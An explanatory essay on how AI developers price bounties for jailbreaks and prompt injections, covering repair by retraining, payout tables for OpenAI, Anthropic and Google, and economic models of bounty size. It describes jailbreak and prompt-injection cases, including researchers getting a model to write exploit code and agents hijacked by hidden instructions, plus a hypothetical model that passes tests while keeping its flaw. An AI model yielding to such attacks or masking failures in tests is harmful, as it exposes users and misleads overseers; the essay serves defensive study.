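# How to price rewards for finding failures in AI models that are retrained

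## What a reward for a model failure pays for

A bounty is a payment an organisation offers outsiders for reporting a flaw in one of its products. Software companies have paid bounties for years, mostly through platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which collect the reports and process the payments. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) counts bounty programmes among the standard tools large firms use to manage vulnerabilities. Some companies that train AI models now offer bounties for failures of the models themselves.

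The failure is often a jailbreak, an input that makes a model do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. Many jailbreaks are narrow and unlock one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that defeats the safeguards across a whole set of forbidden requests. The finder is the outside person or team that discovers and reports the failure. The developer is the company that trains the model, pays the bounty and repairs the failure.

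A developer who pays a bounty for a software flaw can usually remove that flaw for good. The benefit of paying for a jailbreak is less certain, because developers repair models largely by training them further, which changes how often a failure occurs but may not eliminate it.

### A software bug, from discovery to payment

Suppose a web shop lets customers download their invoices, and a finder notices that changing the invoice number in the address brings up a stranger's invoice. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated vulnerability reports since 1988, divides the life of such a flaw into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment (*Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*). Under OpenAI's (2025) policy for flaws in its own software, for example, the company aims to acknowledge a report within three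 business days. Its security team then confirms the flaw and judges its severity, and the finder keeps the details private while the company works on a fix. Afterwards the finder may receive public credit and, if the report came through the bounty programme, money.

According to CERT/CC's *Analysis and Remediation*, engineers repair a flaw by isolating it in the code, changing the code to eliminate it, testing the change and distributing the new version. In the web shop, an engineer finds the few lines that fetch an invoice and adds a check that the invoice belongs to the person asking. The finder can then repeat the trick to confirm that it no longer works. CERT/CC uses the word "remediation" only for a repair that removes the flaw. It calls reducing the impact of a flaw that remains "mitigation", which it regards as a stopgap at best.

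Software repairs don't always remove the whole problem. A report often describes only one of the ways attackers can reach a flaw, and CERT/CC advises engineers to look for others before assuming that the flaw occurs only under the reported conditions. Programmers also copy faulty code between projects. Still, every route to the flaw leads to the same faulty lines, and an engineer can search the code for whatever calls them.

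Usually, only the first valid report of a flaw earns the bounty. Oyama and colleagues build on an economic model by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang in which finders and attackers race for each serious flaw. If a finder wins, the company pays the bounty and suffers no damage from that flaw. If an attacker wins, the company suffers the damage, notices the flaw and patches it. Either way the race ends, on the assumption that the company closes a flaw once it knows about it.

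### A jailbreak on the same path

An incident in June 2026 challenged that assumption. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model, with prompts that got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their findings and placed export controls on the model three days after its release. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the end of the month.

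Most finders have trouble working out where to send a report. OpenAI's software policy excludes jailbreaks and refers finders to other channels. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that many developers offer no official channel. Developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), for *FLARE-AI*, that a report needs to identify the model, the version and the access route (website, programming interface or another company's product), since each combination may behave differently. But most of the twelve reporting systems surveyed in that paper ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text field.

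Validation also differs. The invoice trick works every time, whereas a jailbreak has an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the failure. The Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March covers a related attack, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. To qualify, the attack must work at least half the time. Severity depends partly on what attackers can already do with other tools. Under a draft scale from Anthropic, graders consider how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it needs and how easily others could obtain it. The Amazon finding was minor by the first measure because several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities.

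Unlike the engineer repairing the invoice page, Anthropic had no faulty line of code to correct, so it trained an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors the conversation and blocks dangerous requests. The new classifier stops the technique described in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but that figure doesn't measure how well it would stop the variants an attacker would try next. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, whereas adding an ownership check to the invoice page doesn't turn away customers who want their own invoices.

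Deploying a fix is the only phase that is easier with a model than with conventional software. Software companies usually depend on their customers to install a patch, while a developer that runs the model on its own servers can replace it for everyone at once.

### Why nobody can point to the repaired place

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a study of 264 AI vendors' disclosure policies, contrasts ordinary software, which people write as explicit instructions, with AI systems, which operate on probabilistic rules learned from data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that flaws in AI systems are often harder to identify precisely, though they can be easy to exploit. A large model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights. Training adjusts many of them together to make the wanted answers more likely on the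 training examples and, the developer hopes, on similar inputs. The developer has to measure how far the change extends, because nobody can yet determine this from the weights.

The results for "fake chain-of-thought" attacks in OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) illustrate such measurements. In these attacks, the attacker plants text that imitates the model's own reasoning. They succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and succeed less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt had a one-in-ten chance and the attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Training can push the rate much lower. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of the direct prompt injections written by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. The test settings were new to the model, but OpenAI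 had used the same attacker in its training, so other people's attacks might succeed more often.

Developers and finders disagree about how hard these repairs are. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples, and Anthropic's new classifier was ready in under three weeks. But a report's worth depends on how much the repair covers and how long it lasts, and the speed of the repair has little bearing on either.

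### The repairs open to a developer

Retraining is any further training of a model or its filters, whether to repair a failure or to make a new version. Fine-tuning, one form of retraining, trains a finished model a little more on a chosen set of examples. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for the agent in its web browser. An automated attacker searches for instructions that hijack the agent, and OpenAI trains the agent on the attacks it currently fails to resist, then releases the new version to all users. OpenAI acknowledges in the same post that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

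The developer can also leave the model unchanged and retrain a filter, a separate system that screens the model's inputs or outputs, such as Anthropic's classifier. The model itself keeps the dangerous ability. Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably innocent, as a safety margin. A wider margin catches more attacks but annoys more customers.

A quicker repair is to change the instructions that a developer places in the model's context to tell it how to behave. This requires no training, but it works only as well as the model follows those instructions, and many attacks make the model less likely to follow them.

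Finally, the developer can restrict the product. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners. When Fable 5's filters block a request, Anthropic sends it to a weaker model. OpenAI's browser agent asks the user to confirm a purchase before completing it. A restriction is the repair most like a software patch, since ordinary code can enforce it and engineers can check that code, but it makes the product less useful to customers.

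Developers usually run several of these defences together, which makes any single report harder to value. A jailbreak that gets past the filter may still fail because the model was trained to refuse, or staff may catch it later when they review suspicious accounts.

### Three ways a repair by training can fall short

An invented example shows the difference. A chatbot refuses to write fraudulent messages in a bank's name, but a finder discovers that it will write them if the request is framed as a Welsh translation exercise. The underlying cause is that the model treats language exercises as harmless whatever they contain. The developer fine-tunes it on several hundred such exercises with a refusal as the correct answer, and the Welsh trick stops working.

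A partial fix stops some forms of a failure but not others. For example, the model may refuse a request in Welsh but still comply with it in Basque. The important measure is the fix's coverage, which is the share of the failure's expected damage that it prevents once attackers have adapted to it. A fix can block every prompt in the original report and still have low coverage if attackers can cause the same failure with other prompts.

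A regression is a failure that was fixed in one version of a model and returns in a later one. Suppose the fix made the chatbot refuse in every language. Six months later the developer trains a new version to be more useful to translators, and the Welsh exercise works again.

Symptom suppression is a repair that stops a failure from showing in tests but leaves its cause in place. This time the model passes every test, including held-out tests, which use cases that were not used to make the fix. But it still treats language exercises as harmless. It has learned to refuse them only when they come as short, single questions, which is the form all the tests happen to use, so it still writes the message in the middle of a long working session.

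The developer discovers these shortcomings at different times, which matters for payment. It can check whether a fix is partial on the day of the repair by varying the attack. A regression cannot appear until there is a new version, and the finder may have been paid months before then. Attack tests may miss symptom suppression entirely, in which case the developer learns of it only by studying the cause or after the failure does damage.

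### Ceiling, floor and the question of price

The ceiling on a bounty is the report's value to the developer, which is roughly the damage it helps avert minus the cost of checking it and making the repair. A software report that arrives before attackers find the flaw averts all the damage from that flaw, but a jailbreak report averts only the damage that the repair prevents, and only for as long as the repair lasts.

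The price floor is the least a finder will accept. Oyama and colleagues assume that a finder takes part only if the expected payoff covers the costs, and a simplified version of their condition gives the floor directly. Let *c* be the cost of searching and reporting, *q* the chance that the search ends in a paid report, and *r* the value of the reputation that a valid report brings. The smallest acceptable bounty *p* is then

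*p* = *c*/*q* − *r*.

If, for example, a finder spends $2,000 worth of time on each search, expects one search in five to earn a bounty, and values the credit for a find at $1,000, the bounty must be at least $9,000 to make searching worthwhile. A better offer from another buyer raises that minimum.

That formula doesn't depend on whether the repair holds. A partial or short-lived fix lowers the ceiling but doesn't change the floor, and if the ceiling falls below the floor, no bounty suits both sides. Doubts about repair already shape programme rules. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that certain model problems "cannot be fixed directly", and OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty will consider flaws outside its listed categories if they come with "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

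The unit of payment is harder to define for AI models than for software, where one faulty check earns one bounty. The Welsh and Basque exercises could count as one failure or two. Paying for each prompt encourages finders to submit trivial variants, but paying for each underlying cause requires the developer to identify the cause, which may take longer than fixing it. A single technique may also work on several companies' models, which makes it unclear which companies owe the finder and how much.

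Two British agencies, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, have welcomed bounties for defeating model safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that they left open what incentives finders need, how to judge severity and how developers should mitigate the weaknesses reported. For a developer setting a bounty, these questions come down to how much to pay, what unit to pay for and when to pay. The answers depend on one another. A developer that pays in full on the day of the report bears the whole risk of a failed repair, while delaying payment until the next version shifts part of that risk to a finder who has no say in how the developer trains the model.

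## What AI companies pay and what they exclude

OpenAI and Anthropic offer tens of thousands of dollars for a universal jailbreak that unlocks dangerous knowledge of biology. Their public bounty programmes, like Google's, generally exclude other jailbreaks. The table gives the maximum rewards the three companies have offered for failures of their AI systems and, for comparison, OpenAI's rewards for ordinary security flaws.

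| Programme | Date of the rate | What earns the reward | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI biology bounty, GPT-5 | August 2025 | One prompt that unlocks all ten test questions | $25,000 |
| | | Several prompts that together unlock all ten | $10,000 |
| OpenAI biology bounty, GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | One prompt that unlocks all five test questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI biology bounty, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | A universal jailbreak | $50,000 |
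| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | March 2026 | Hijacking of AI agents and other listed harms | $7,500 |
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | November 2026 | A critical flaw in a core product | $30,000 before bonuses |
| | | An exceptional critical flaw | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
| Anthropic jailbreak bounties | August 2024 | A new universal jailbreak | $15,000 |
| | May 2025 | A universal jailbreak | $25,000 |
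| | June 2026 (as reported) | A new universal jailbreak | $35,000 |
| Google AI rewards | June 2026 (as reported) | The most serious class of flaw in a top-priority product | $20,000 |

### Rewards for universal jailbreaks

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered its largest reward for a universal jailbreak. Finders had to make GPT-5 answer ten biology and chemistry questions that its safeguards should block, starting from a fresh chat and without triggering OpenAI's moderation. The first to do it with a single prompt would earn $25,000, and the first team to do it with several prompts would earn $10,000. Both rewards required answers to the same ten questions, so the extra $15,000 was for a prompt that an attacker could probably reuse on other questions.

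OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top reward at $25,000 but cut the test to five questions and listed no fixed prize for using several prompts. It covered the model only inside Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application. In July OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent for GPT-5.6 and later models. In its announcement, OpenAI gave no reason for the increase. It may now value these reports more, or its newer models may take longer to break.

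Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on July 27, and after that only GPT-5.6 was in scope. A jailbreak that works only on GPT-5.5 therefore earns nothing, no matter how many customers still use that model. The rule also means that finders have to establish exactly which version their jailbreak works on.

Anthropic has raised its maximum reward in steps. By August 2024 it already had an invitation-only programme that rewarded reports of safety flaws in its released models, although Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that month that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found such flaws in chatbot outputs. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* added rewards of up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks, defined as those that got the model to answer a set number of harmful questions. Anthropic's *Testing our safety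 defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) raised the maximum to $25,000 for a round that closed on May 18, 2025. Four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme on Claude Opus 4. The $35,000 figure comes from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critical essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026.

The 2024 and 2025 rounds tested safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released. A developer can still redesign a filter before any customer depends on it, so a report can be useful even if it doesn't point to a narrow repair. Anthropic also wanted to know whether its filters were strong enough for the safety standard it planned to apply to more capable models. A round in which good finders fail gives it some evidence that they are.

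Both companies select who may take part and require a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's agreements for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 cover all prompts, model outputs, findings and communications, which keeps dangerous techniques from spreading but also hides how often anyone has won. The agreements probably also raise the lowest reward that finders will accept, because they gain less reputation from work they cannot describe. More is public about Anthropic's jailbreak challenge of early 2025, in which four teams earned a total of $55,000, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

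### Rewards and rules for other failures

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which opened to the public in March 2026, mainly covers agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as browsing or sending email. It pays for reports of prompt injections that hijack a user's agent, agents that perform forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, and outputs that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning. It also covers ways of evading account bans and other abuse controls. Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI's examples are making a model use rude language or repeat information that anyone could find with a search engine.

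*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* calls OpenAI's 50% threshold for prompt injections far too high, because a flaw that works in only one scenario can still do serious damage. The objection is strong where attackers can reach many people at once. If 10,000 agents read a web page containing a hidden instruction, an attack that succeeds 1% of the time would hijack about 100 of them.

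The threshold does make reports easier to check. To have a 95% chance of seeing an attack succeed at least once, a reviewer needs five attempts if it works half the time and 59 if it works one time in twenty. But reviewers can automate repeated attempts, so the effort saved hardly justifies rejecting a rare failure with severe consequences. The essay also quotes a more flexible passage from OpenAI's rules, under which the company accepts less reliable attacks if the result is "still high impact" and the finder shows that it was not a fluke.

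Google paid more than $12 million in bounties across its products in 2022, and in October 2023 it extended its programme to AI-specific flaws (Google, 2023). According to the June essay, Google now sets each reward by the type of flaw and the importance of the product. Harmful actions by an AI system and leaks of sensitive data rank highest, and a flaw in Google Search earns more than the same flaw in NotebookLM, a research assistant. The maximum reward is $20,000. Google doesn't pay for jailbreaks that only produce forbidden content, or for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

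Under a policy dated May 2026, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations from its security bounty and asks finders to email them to a separate address. It has also opened a channel on HackerOne for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking. Under the security policy, Anthropic pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause, and only the first reproducible report counts. It applies this rule even when a fix is still in progress. For example, it is working on a broad fix for flaws that let commands bypass the permission prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent, and warns that it will probably close new reports as duplicates if that fix will cover them. Such a rule would be much harder to apply fairly to jailbreaks.

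Someone who finds an ordinary jailbreak can also offer it to a buyer other than the developer. 0DIN, an outside bounty programme for generative AI, rewards jailbreaks, prompt injections and training data leaks according to their severity and impact (0DIN, *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*).

### What OpenAI has actually paid

Maximum rewards are a poor guide to what finders receive. In March, a few days after the Safety Bug Bounty's public launch, Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* reported that OpenAI had rewarded two vulnerabilities, with an average payment of $500. By June, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* counted six awards in total and an average of $250 over the previous three months. Since $250 is the programme's minimum, every award in those three months must have been $250. If the March average covered both of the first two awards,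 OpenAI had paid about $2,000 in all.

The essay dates the start of the programme to July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it. The most likely explanation is that the programme ran privately first, since OpenAI's announcement describes the launch of a "public" bounty. The two awards within days of the launch fit that explanation, but neither OpenAI nor the essay confirms it. The programme looks less active if the earlier date is right. Six awards since July 2025 would be roughly one every two months, compared with about two a month if counted from March.

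The essay considers three reasons for the low numbers: OpenAI's systems may already be robust, too few people may know about the programme, or OpenAI may be interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. It finds the first most likely. The published figures aren't enough to determine which is right because they don't show how many reports OpenAI rejected, or why. Low rewards could also have discouraged finders. At $250 a report, a finder who expects one search in five to earn a bounty, and places no value on the credit, breaks even only if each search costs $50 or less.

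OpenAI's security programme has been much busier. It rewarded 409 vulnerabilities, about twelve a month, between April 2023 and the safety programme's launch, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. A few days later, Quinn put the total at 417 and the average payment over the previous three months at $590.95. Typical payments in the two programmes were therefore close in March 2026, although the security programme's maximum was more than thirteen times as high. That maximum had risen from $20,000 to $100,000 a year earlier, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* (2025), but evidently very few reports earned anywhere near it.

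In November 2026 OpenAI raised the security rewards that finders are more likely to earn than the top one. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. The base reward for an exceptional critical flaw stayed at $100,000, but bonuses for well-documented reports and for regular contributors can bring the total to $172,000. OpenAI values a reliable demonstration of a flaw because it helps engineers isolate and fix the bug.

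OpenAI also applied the new rates to reports still awaiting a bounty, and it is paying the difference on bounties it awarded in the 30 days before the announcement. This affects whether finders gain by holding reports back. Anthropic's security policy, by contrast, keeps the old terms for vulnerabilities disclosed before a policy change.

A universal biology jailbreak can earn $50,000 from OpenAI. This is more than an ordinary critical security flaw can earn ($30,000 before bonuses), but half the base reward for an exceptional one. When the Safety Bug Bounty launched, its maximum reward was a quarter of the current maximum for an ordinary critical flaw. Unless OpenAI has also raised its safety rewards since that launch, the November changes widened the gap between the two public programmes.

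### How common the exclusions are

Piao and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on scope. They searched bounty platforms, company websites and the web for the rules that 264 companies set on reporting vulnerabilities. They chose the companies from product lists that Gartner, a market research firm, published for nine AI categories. The sample includes companies that train models, companies that build applications on other firms' models, and suppliers of AI tools.

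The researchers found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies, or 36%. About 40% offered bounties, 16% accepted reports under published rules but paid nothing, and most of the rest gave only a contact address. Only 48 companies mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. The researchers classified those passages by hand and used archived pages to trace changes up to August 2025. Two of them independently coded a sample of 100 passages and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement).

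The companies were readiest to accept failures that resemble ordinary security breaches. This table shows how often the policies placed selected types of failure in or out of scope:

| Type of failure | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond a user's permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its outputs) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
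| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small and leave out most of the sample, because most policies never mention AI. A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept a report of a prompt injection that leaks customer data. The study also could not measure private programmes, which is where OpenAI pays for universal jailbreaks. The table is therefore better evidence of what companies invite from the public than of everything they will pay for.

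Only 33 bounty programmes published rewards that applied to AI vulnerabilities. Twenty of them used the same scale for AI vulnerabilities as for other flaws. Of the 13 with separate scales, nine paid more for AI vulnerabilities than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No programme offered more for an AI flaw than for its most severe conventional flaw. OpenAI's 2026 rates follow the same pattern, even with its private biology bounty included.

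### Does the lack of a fix explain the exclusion of jailbreaks?

OpenAI has defended its exclusion by saying that it cannot fix such problems directly, and Google has argued that fully mitigating jailbreaks may be infeasible. But Piao and colleagues found that only two companies said they excluded any kind of AI vulnerability because it could not be patched. Eight cited too little demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five cited failures that finders could not reproduce reliably, and four accepted the risk as low.

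OpenAI's rules also count against this argument, because the company pays for prompt injections even though it doubts that anyone will ever fully solve them. Prompt injections and jailbreaks differ more clearly in who is harmed. A prompt injection turns a user's agent against that user, whereas someone who jailbreaks a chatbot has chosen to do it. Google excludes jailbreaks on these grounds, because they affect only the user's own session. That is a good reason to exclude a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear, but a poor reason to exclude one that helps the user defraud or injure someone else.

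Private biology bounties further weaken the argument. OpenAI will now pay $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, even though it is no easier to repair than a narrow one. Developers can also act on a report of a particular jailbreak, as Anthropic did when it trained a new classifier after the Amazon report.

Google's other argument, that abuse risks are often inherent in a product's features, is partly right. A model that writes persuasive email for a charity can write it for a fraudster, and no repair will remove the second ability without affecting the first. The argument is weaker for detailed help with biological weapons, which few customers need. Google uses it to explain why abuse reports have a separate channel, but a company can still pay for reports sent through a separate channel. Excluding these failures altogether can also leave out common problems. Piao and colleagues found that discrimination,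 toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents they linked to companies in their sample, while only 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems.

Developers have one sound reason to be cautious about paying for every working prompt. If retraining stops one wording and leaves a hundred others, what they owe has no natural limit. OpenAI avoided this in its GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 biology bounties by fixing the questions in advance and reserving the full reward for the first universal jailbreak. It could therefore offer a large sum without first deciding how many separate flaws the model had.

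## What a report is worth to the developer

The ceiling on a bounty is easiest to work out for a repair that stops the whole failure for good. In that case it is

*V* = *a* × *D* × *T* − *H*,

where *a* is the chance that attackers have the failure and use it in a given month, *D* is the damage in a month when they do, *T* is the number of months the failure would otherwise have stayed open, and *H* is the cost of checking the report and making the repair.

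The chatbot that writes fraudulent bank messages when the request looks like a Welsh exercise is an example, again with invented numbers. Each month there is a 20% chance that attackers are using the trick, and a month of fraud costs the developer $200,000 in compensation, staff time and lost customers, so the expected damage is $40,000 a month. If the trick would have kept working for 12 months, until the developer replaced the model, a complete and lasting repair avoids $480,000 in expected damage. If checking the report and retraining the model cost $30,000, the ceiling on the reward is $450,000.

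The saving starts when the repair reaches customers, so each month of delay after the report lowers the ceiling by $40,000. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) examined 1,417 software flaws disclosed through the Zero Day Initiative, which gives vendors 120 days to fix what it reports. The median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. A developer that took that long to fix the Welsh trick would lose between a quarter and a third of the $480,000.

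### Whether someone else would have found it

The hardest numbers to estimate are the chance that attackers know about the failure and how long it would have gone unfixed without the report. Sivagnanam, Atefi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs*, point out that even a report of a severe flaw can be worth little, because the company's own staff might have found the flaw before any attacker did, or attackers might have found it only after the software was obsolete, or never.

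A study of 21,169 valid security reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, examined whether outsiders merely duplicate the work of staff. Outsiders sent 9,537 of the reports, Google's staff wrote 4,127, and automated tools produced the rest. Outsiders and staff found different kinds of flaws. In publicly released versions, memory buffer errors made up 43% of the staff's reports but only 22% of the outsiders', who reported more flaws in the user interface. Statistical tests confirmed that the two groups' reports differed in severity, type and location.

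A follow-up by Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, also found differences between insiders and outsiders in Firefox. This is good evidence that outsiders add something, but it doesn't show that staff would have missed any particular flaw. An AI developer can test that more directly by running its own automated attacker on the unrepaired model to see whether it finds the reported jailbreak.

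How often two people find the same flaw independently, known as the rediscovery rate, gives a rough idea of how likely attackers are to find it. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated the rate from more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, in a paper whose abstract Schneier (2017) reproduces in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*. The estimates vary widely:

| Flaws studied | Share found again | Source |
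|---|---|---|
| Chromium, released versions | 8.63% | Atefi and colleagues |
| Chromium, development versions | 4.26% | Atefi and colleagues |
| Firefox, released versions | 9.27% | Atefi and colleagues |
| Firefox, development versions | 12.37% | Atefi and colleagues |
| Several vendors' products | 15–20% within a year | Schneier |
| Flaws that someone is keeping secret | about 5.7% a year | Lbath and colleagues |

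The browser figures cover only people who reported what they found, and once a company fixes a bug, usually no one else can report it. The true rate of rediscovery is therefore higher than the recorded rate.

These rates are much lower than the 20% a month in the running example. Suppose instead that no attacker has the Welsh trick on the day of the report, and that the chance of one finding it within a year is 20%, spread evenly over the year. The chance that attackers have it then averages about 11% over the 12 months, and the avoided damage falls from $480,000 to about $269,000. If the chance of an attacker finding it is 5.7% a year, the avoided damage falls to about $75,000. The flat 20% suits a failure that attackers may already be using.

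Rediscovery has become faster since most of these estimates were made. Willy Tarreau, a software developer quoted by Willison (2026), says that the Linux kernel's security list now receives five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week about two years earlier. Every day, the list now receives reports of the same bug from different people, which Tarreau says "never happened before". In a mailing-list reply on *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Greg KH (2026) says that duplicate reports of kernel flaws arrive within a few days, before developers can merge a fix. *HoF-Bench* (2026) found experimentally that models weaker than the best available could rediscover most of a set of real flaws that an AI tool had found earlier, although no single run found most of them. The test supplied the faulty files, so the models had less to search than an attacker would.

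When a failure is likely to be rediscovered quickly, a report is worth more because attackers are more likely to know about it, but worth less because another honest finder is more likely to report it soon. If a second report of the Welsh trick would have arrived two weeks after the first, the first prevents only two weeks of damage, or $20,000. A developer shouldn't apply that figure to every report, because the second finder may be searching only for the bounty.

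### When many flaws do the same damage

Even if attackers would certainly have found a flaw, removing it achieves little when they can easily switch to another. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) discusses Schneier's question of whether vulnerabilities are "sparse", so that each repair makes software safer, or "dense", so that the supply never runs out. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* cites a theoretical argument by Anderson that a large number of flaws, each unlikely to be found, favours the attacker, because an attacker needs only one of them while the defender has to find nearly all.

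Evidence from software is mixed on whether finding flaws uses up the supply. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) found signs that researchers were using up the flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system, but newer data showed a slower decline that started later. In 2026 the supply of old flaws showed no sign of running out. Lbath and colleagues found that, among software whose age they could establish, people were reporting severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025.

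Density can change the report's value in the running example more than any other input. Suppose ten tricks produce the same fraudulent bank messages, and each independently has a 20% chance of being known to attackers in a given month. Attackers then have at least one of them 89.3% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Removing the Welsh trick lowers this to 86.6%. That drop of 2.7 percentage points is worth about $64,000 over the year, compared with $480,000 if the Welsh trick were the only one. But a report that let the developer remove all ten at once would avoid about $2.1 million in losses. The developer therefore has reason to pay much more for a report that exposes a shared cause than for another working prompt.

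Jailbreaks and prompt injections are probably dense across a model as a whole, as OpenAI's doubts about ever fully solving prompt injection suggest. Errata Security proposes a third possibility for software, that flaws are sparse in any one well-studied program but endless across the world's code. Flaws may be distributed the same way across a model's safeguards. A developer might find most of the practical ways to get detailed help with a biological weapon while people keep finding new ways to make the model swear. If so, it makes economic sense for OpenAI to pay $50,000 for a universal biology jailbreak and nothing for rude language.

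### The race between finders and attackers

The developer still has to decide how much of that value to offer, up to the ceiling. In *Merchants of vulnerabilities* by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024), the developer chooses a bounty by predicting how finders and attackers will respond to it. The developer first sets a release date and announces its bounties. Then *n* expert finders and *m* attackers decide how hard to search for a severe flaw, which exists with probability *K*. A finder who discovers the flaw first gets the bounty *p* and reputation worth *r*. If an attacker discovers it first, the attacker gets an illicit gain *W* and the developer suffers a loss *L*.

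Searching harder improves a person's chance of being first, but each extra bit of effort costs more than the last. If *w* measures that cost and is the same for both sides, the chance that some attacker wins the race is

*B* = *m*/(*n* + *m*) × [1 + *nK*(*W* − *r* − *p*) / (*w*(*n* + *m*)(*n* + *m* − 1))].

A higher bounty lowers *B* because it makes finders search harder. It also raises the developer's bill whenever a finder wins. The bounty that minimises the developer's expected cost is

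*p*\* = ½(*L* + *W* − *r*) − *w*(*n* + *m*)(*n* + *m* − 1)/(2*mK*).

The best bounty therefore rises by 50 cents for each extra dollar of possible loss and falls by 50 cents for each extra dollar of reputation. In this model, attackers ignore minor flaws, so the best bounty for a minor flaw is half the expected cost of leaving it for users to find.

Suppose there are five finders and five attackers, and a 50% chance that a severe flaw exists. If an attacker finds it first, the developer loses $200,000 and the attacker gains $50,000. If a finder does, the finder gains reputation worth $5,000. With a search cost of *w* = 5 (counting money in thousands), the best bounty is $32,500. It lowers the attackers' chance of finding an existing flaw first from 62.5% to 53.5%, and the developer's expected cost from $62,500 to about $61,000. The saving is small because the developer also has to pay the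 bounty in the 37.5% of races that finders would have won for reputation alone.

Gal-Or and colleagues prove that a bounty programme raises profit whenever the best bounty is positive and both sides have some chance of winning. Their result leaves out fixed running costs, such as legal work and staff. Oyama and colleagues extend the model to include the cost of checking reports. The original model also supports invitation-only programmes like the biology bounties, because each finder searches less hard when there are more rivals. Against ten attackers, the developer does best to invite about five experts.

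### Assumptions that fail for trained models

The assumption that winning the race closes the flaw is nearly true of software. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. With a jailbreak, a finder can win the race and collect the bounty while attackers carry on with a variant, so *L* should include only the damage that the repair prevents. If the repair prevented 70% of the damage, the best bounty in the example would fall from $32,500 to $2,500.

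A flaw may also stay open after an attacker exploits it. Gal-Or and colleagues argue that exploiting a flaw often alerts the company, which then blocks other attackers, though they allow for cases where several attackers quietly exploit the same flaw. Quiet misuse is probably more common with jailbreaks. A fraudster who has a chatbot write fake bank messages hasn't broken into anything, and many fraudsters can use the same trick at once. The loss from letting attackers exploit a flaw first may therefore last longer than the model assumes, which would make a report more valuable.

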